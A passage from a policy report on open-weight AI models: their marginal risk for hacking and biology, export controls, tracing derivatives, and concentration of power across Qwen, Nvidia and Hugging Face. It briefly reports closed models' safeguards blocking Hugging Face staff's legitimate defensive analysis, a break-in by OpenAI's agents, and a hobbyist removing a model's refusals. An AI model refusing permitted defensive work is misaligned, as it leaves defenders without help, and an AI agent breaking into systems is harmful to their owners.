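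On the other side, closed-model companies would benefit if regulators looked harder at their open rivals, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Two days before the open letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, and it had reasons to do both because it sells closed models and publishes open ones.

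Amodei writes that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, which supports his claim. His call for action against distillation is harder to separate from Anthropic's business interests, since distillers are copying its product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but thinks limits on access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

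### Do open weights add risk?

An open model adds little risk if people could do the same harm without it. In a 2024 paper, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this added risk "marginal risk" and proposed a framework for assessing it. Under the framework, anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should say what the threat is, how much of that harm already happens with existing tools, how well existing defences work, how much risk an open model adds, and how easily defenders could adapt. They found that most studies available at the time skipped some of these steps and could not show how much risk open models added. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images.

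Suppose 1,000 people try to break into small firms and 50 succeed with ordinary hacking tools. With a new open model, 80 succeed. The model's marginal risk is the extra 30 break-ins. If 70 would have succeeded with a closed model, whose owner catches only some misuse, then only 10 of those 30 result from publishing the weights.

The answer depends on which models the new one is compared with, and developers can choose the comparison. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. This was a reasonable test, because users could make the same kind of changes after release. The trained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, but slightly better than other open models at some biology tasks.

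Comparing each release with the previous one can hide a large total increase in risk, though. If every new open model let attackers succeed 10% more often than the last, a rule that allowed increases of 10% would permit all of them, and after seven releases attackers would succeed nearly twice as often.

The evidence on hacking has changed most since 2024. The House chairs cite a September 2026 report in which an American AI company found that the newest open model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete working attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because of its abilities. If the finding is right, the release of Z.ai's model created real marginal risk, because it gave the public something that no closed company was then willing to sell without restrictions.

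The chairs conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in this field. In October, Epoch AI still estimated the gap at six to seven months. The two figures measure different things but are close. On either figure, attackers could download in the autumn roughly the capabilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in the spring.

Cases of actual misuse are weaker evidence. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using an AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson add in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, so neither case on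 its own shows that the attacks depended on open weights. Most of the documented crime that RUSI reviewed involved closed models.

There is less public evidence on biology, and it is older. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 studies, one by the US National Academies of Sciences on specialised biology software and one by the research organisation RAND mainly on general language models. Both found that making a biological weapon still took a lot of expertise. RAND thought language models were quickly approaching expert level, while the National Academies mentioned them only as a possible future concern. Much stronger models have come out since, so a regulator can't use either study to judge whether a model published in December 2026 is safe.

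### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The signatories of the open letter argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good example. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. The staff used open-weight models to help investigate instead. A company with closed models could fix this by approving known defenders in advance, but a small firm may not have time to apply during a break-in.

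Amodei replies that attackers and defenders don't benefit equally from the same tool, and biology is his strongest case. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon using easily bought materials. Defenders would then have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine, which takes years even in the best case. Having more people run the same model would not shorten that time by much.

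Hacking falls in between. A model that finds a software flaw helps the software's maker fix it and an attacker exploit it, so a lot depends on who gets the model first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. Z.ai did something similar with an open model, GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the model in August.

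A short, compulsory head start of this kind might be the most useful release rule for hacking abilities. It would delay the developer by weeks, and small firms that closed companies don't approve could still use the finished model. It would do less for hospitals and councils with old software that nobody repairs, because they would still be exposed on release day.

### Can one country's limits work?

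An American limit on release binds American developers, but many American users have already turned to Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that US users requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. The figure leaves out other services and companies that run models on their own machines. If Meta and OpenAI had to hold back their next open models, many of these users would download the next Qwen model instead.

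A US ban on particular Chinese models would cover Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, because they are American, but not ModelScope, the Chinese hub, or people who share files directly. It might also fail in court. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, warns that banning freely available models could conflict with the US constitution's protection of speech. He and another analyst think government purchasing rules and published findings about security risks would work better.

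MacCarthy and Amodei both call for China's cooperation. Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons because China would be a victim too. MacCarthy suggests making safety reviews a condition of selling in the US, which would give Washington something to bargain with.

China may impose limits for its own reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and secure, controllable AI in a July speech, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Since then the signs have pointed towards control. In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also limit the use abroad of models judged "world-leading".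 Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' hacking abilities.

So the argument that limits are useless because China will publish weights anyway is weaker than it was in July. But the draft would protect Chinese security, and nothing obliges Beijing to hold back a model that threatens only other countries. Companies in a third country could also become the main publishers of open weights.

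Limits on chips work more slowly and don't depend on anyone's consent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the lag of Chinese models at up to nine months if controls on chips and distillation keep tightening, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open models. Reuters found in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that distillation eases the shortage of chips (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). A longer lag would give software makers and health officials a few more months to prepare for dangerous weights, but it would not stop anyone from publishing them.

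### What a release rule would do for tracing

A pre-release rule would mostly improve records on companies that officials can already find. If a developer had to submit its model for testing, the testers could keep the file, its hashes and a set of secret prompts for recognising models derived from it. If the developer later took down its page, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, investigators would still have a certified original to compare with a suspicious file.

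Restricting downloads to approved researchers would create a list of recipients, like the one Meta had for the first LLaMA model. The list would not show who had leaked a file unless each copy carried its own watermark. These measures would apply only to the few models above the danger threshold.

Llama 2 70B would not be one of them today, and the hobbyist's version probably would not be either. The regulator in the household-app case would gain a certified copy of Llama 2, which it can already download, but would learn nothing more about the hobbyist or the second user.

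The House chairs' proposal depends much more on tracing than the others do. A contractor can keep Chinese models out of federal contract work only if it knows which base model its software was built on. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, so a contractor that bought it on launch day could have broken such a rule without knowing. The chairs write that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If the supplier ran the model on its own servers, officials might be able to test only the model's answers.

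Congress would also have to decide whether an American model trained on Qwen's answers counts as Chinese, since it may contain none of Qwen's weights. If a ban by origin shut small developers out of government work for naming Qwen in the base-model field, more of them would leave the field empty, and officials would lose one of the few clues to a model's origin that developers now volunteer.

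## Does the spread of open-weight models disperse power over AI?

Open-weight models have given many more people the power to run and modify AI models. They have done much less to spread control over which base models others build on, and a few companies still control the chips and money behind AI. The companies at the top have changed, though. Developers now mostly choose base models from Chinese firms, and Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, is buying the largest model hub.

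The hobbyist in the household-app example can run Llama 2 and remove its refusals without asking Meta, but had no say in its training data, can't make Meta publish a successor, and needs chips that only a few companies design.

### Who makes the models people download

The best evidence that power has spread comes from Longpre and colleagues, who studied 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the site's models but only 2.4% of its downloads.

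They sorted producers into companies, universities, non-profits, community groups and individual users. They assigned each organisation to the country where it has its headquarters, and put groups without a clear home in a separate international or online category. They did not assign individuals to a country, to protect their privacy.

| Type of producer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
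| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Most of the shift came in 2023, when companies' share fell 24 points. It fell only eight more over the next two years, and individual users' share has hardly moved since 2024. Longpre and colleagues link the shift to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, which led thousands of people to make adapters for particular artistic styles. Language models did not necessarily go through the same change.

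### What a download share can show

A download share shows who uploaded a model, not necessarily who made it. The ten most downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' all-time list include yolo-world-mirror, fav_models, misc and dependencies. Judging by their names, these are copies of other people's files, collected in one place so that a program could fetch them. Together they account for 5% of downloads, all of which a simple count credits to the uploaders.

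Longpre and colleagues also did a count that credited a derivative's downloads to the maker of its base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI still fell from 40–60% of downloads before late 2022 to a marginal share in 2025, while developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to over 50%. Repackaging therefore doesn't explain the three companies' decline.

But the study covers only open models, which earn little of the industry's revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who attribute 80% of usage and 95% of revenue to closed models. Open models' share has probably grown since then. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests passing through the web-hosting company Vercel in June 2026. That figure covers only one company's traffic and doesn't measure spending.

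### A few base models

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 0.1 if ten firms have equal shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

Among models released in the year to August 2025, the ten accounts with the most downloads had shares between 2.2% and 16.4%, which puts the concentration index for accounts at only about 0.05. Concentration is much higher in the choice of which model to build on. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations of prominent language models in February 2026 started from Qwen. Qwen's share alone brings the index for base models to 0.48.

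February was unusual because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen has had at least 40% of new derivatives since May 2025. A 40% share contributes 0.16 to the sum of squared shares, a measure of concentration, and Meta and Google, with about 10% each, bring the total to 0.18. Although anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, a large share of new derivatives start from the same family.

So far, no company has kept the largest share of new derivatives for long. Mistral had 57% in December 2023, and Meta had 44% in August 2024 before falling to 11%. Qwen had 1% in January 2024. A hobbyist can switch by fine-tuning another base model on the same examples, for a few hundred dollars at most. But only a company that can pay to develop a good base model can become the next leader.

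While a company leads in open-weight models, it decides which sizes to release, which languages they support, what the licence allows and which subjects the models avoid. Everyone who builds on the models starts from those decisions. The company can also withhold its next model, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship in the autumn of 2026.

### From American to Chinese base models

Hugging Face put Chinese models at 41% of downloads in the year to early 2026. Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just ahead of the United States at 15.8%. Most of the difference is probably because their total includes models from individual users and online groups, which the study doesn't assign to a country and which make up 57.6% of its downloads. Without them, China has 40% and the United States 37%. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*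 reports similar shares from Hugging Face, 41% and 36.5%. It also says that Hugging Face's figures cover only language models, which may explain some of the gap too.

The lead has since grown. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, cites Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

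American companies also build on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. That share probably overstates how much American companies depend on Chinese models. AMD uploaded many of the adaptations to show how well they run on its chips, and its business would continue without new Chinese models.

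USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that China's cheap, permissively licensed models could let it set the technical standards that govern AI development for years. Some American companies have started to compete again. In the autumn of 2026, Thinking Machines, Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection released open models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, a number Qwen reached about every six hours in February.

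### The repackagers

The account with the largest share of recent downloads, 16.4%, is lmstudio-community, which converts other people's models for LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer. Together with comfy, which does the same for an image-making program, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple computers, it accounts for over 22% of the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted for the year.

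These groups choose which new models to convert, how soon, and how many bits to keep per weight. In practice, a person with a laptop and no technical training can run only models that someone has converted. Hugging Face concludes that such intermediaries steer much of what typical users can run. Their position is fairly easy to challenge because anyone can convert a model and post the result, but a rival can't easily get a place in the program's own menu.

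### Chips, hubs and money

Almost everyone in this chain depends on Nvidia. According to 凤凰网, 41.6% of the leading models on Hugging Face are linked to Nvidia hardware, and about half come without information about the chips their makers trained them on. Nvidia's share is therefore roughly five in six among models whose makers disclosed their chips.

Even the most successful publishers of open weights can't get enough chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) reports leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, of which Huawei could supply 16,000. OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's entire computing power for a single project, an automated research assistant.

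Nvidia has also moved into open-weight models and their distribution. It plans to spend $26 billion over five years on the models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Models tuned for Nvidia chips give developers a reason to keep buying the chips. The purchase of Hugging Face would add the main site where developers download models. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, reportedly because it didn't want one dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). OpenRouter has also been acquired by a larger company, the payments firm Stripe.

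The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and don't mean the department will object. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open, but it could still make models for its own chips easier to find and run.

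### Does open release serve large companies?

In the 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued that openness alone does not disperse power over AI. People can inspect, reuse and extend an open model, but a few companies hold most of the computing power, data and skilled labour needed to make one. Open release can even strengthen those companies, because outsiders find faults and build improvements without pay. When a company's own tools become the standard, as with Meta's PyTorch, which most AI developers use to build models, the company can easily use that work in its products. Widder, West and Whittaker also warned that companies use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.

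Much of what has happened since supports them. Nvidia gives models away and sells the chips they run on. Rai reports that Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Each new developer who adopts Qwen adds derivatives that attract others.

Their argument is weaker as a prediction about which companies would benefit. Meta had the scale, the money and the most popular open models, but it lost its lead to Alibaba's Qwen within about a year. DeepSeek, a much smaller company, took a large part of the market with a few strong releases. Openness made it easier for developers to leave Meta, and most of them moved to another large company.

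### Lower prices and a way out

Supporters of open models reply that users gain power when they can pay less or leave a supplier. There is good evidence that they can pay less. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average of $3.99 each, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. Competition among open models lowers prices further. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in the same week that Nvidia and Reflection released new models.

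The savings are only useful where an open model is good enough. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored below 10%. A laboratory that needs the stronger model has to accept OpenAI's price and terms.

The ability to leave a supplier matters most when the supplier changes its terms or a government intervenes. Rai mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 that cut off overseas access to Claude Fable 5. A foreign firm that relied on Fable 5 would have had to find another model at once. A firm with its own copy of Qwen could have kept using it, and a firm renting Qwen from one cloud company could have moved the same model to another.

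Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that technology companies don't want to hand their core abilities to a service they can't control, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella has also warned against depending on one supplier. Hugging Face and Microsoft both earn money from hosting models, so they benefit from this advice, but the summer's ban suggests it is sound.

### AI under national control

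Governments also argue that open-weight models disperse power among countries. A ministry can download a model, adapt it to local data under national law, and run it on computers inside the country. In 2025, South Korea chose five organisations, including LG and the internet company Naver, to build competitive Korean models. Three Korean models were among the most popular on Hugging Face in February 2026.

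Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. It also describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

These projects are independent to different degrees. A country that fine-tunes Qwen controls how it uses the model but depends on Alibaba for the next one. Switzerland can train its next model itself, though its supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. South Korea's plans include a data-centre partnership with Reflection, an American company. None of these countries controls the whole supply chain, but each would be harder to cut off than one that only buys access to a closed model.

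### Would compliance duties strengthen large firms?

Regulatory paperwork costs about the same however many customers a model has, so a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Current laws on advanced AI mostly avoid putting small producers at this disadvantage by exempting them, but the pressure may come from their customers instead. A firm that is liable for its app will want a supplier that signs its files, hands over test results and promises to cover losses, which Alibaba or Microsoft can do but a hobbyist using a pseudonym can't.

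Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had an effect like this in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

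Regulators could soften the effect for AI by publishing their own tests of popular base models. A small developer could then show customers the same evidence about the base model as a large company could, and would only have to test its own changes.

### Power without accountability

A producer is accountable if other people can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. A hobbyist whose model is used in a firm's app can change what strangers hear from the app without facing either. But the hobbyist has no power to make anyone use the model. The firm chose it, and a customer harmed by the app can claim against the firm.

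This works less well when many firms use the same faulty version. If a hundred of them built apps on the hobbyist's file, each might face its own claim and repair its own product, but nobody could order the hobbyist to warn the others, and the original could stay on the hub for the next firm to download.

Some individual accounts have a very large reach. In Longpre and colleagues' all-time figures, which count downloads in a model's first year, a user called Bingsu accounts for 5.3% of downloads, more than Facebook (4.6%) or OpenAI (3.6%). Much of that share comes from adetailer, a small tool that finds faces and hands in generated pictures so that another program can redraw them. There is no sign that Bingsu has ever done anything harmful, but if somebody stole the account's password and replaced the file, programs that automatically fetch the newest version would load the replacement.

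Knowing who produced a model does not guarantee accountability either. Officials can easily find Alibaba, but a German firm that has built its business on Qwen cannot challenge a decision by Alibaba to stop publishing the weights. The firm can at least see who made that decision and plan around it, whereas adetailer's users depend on Hugging Face to notice the change and lock the account.
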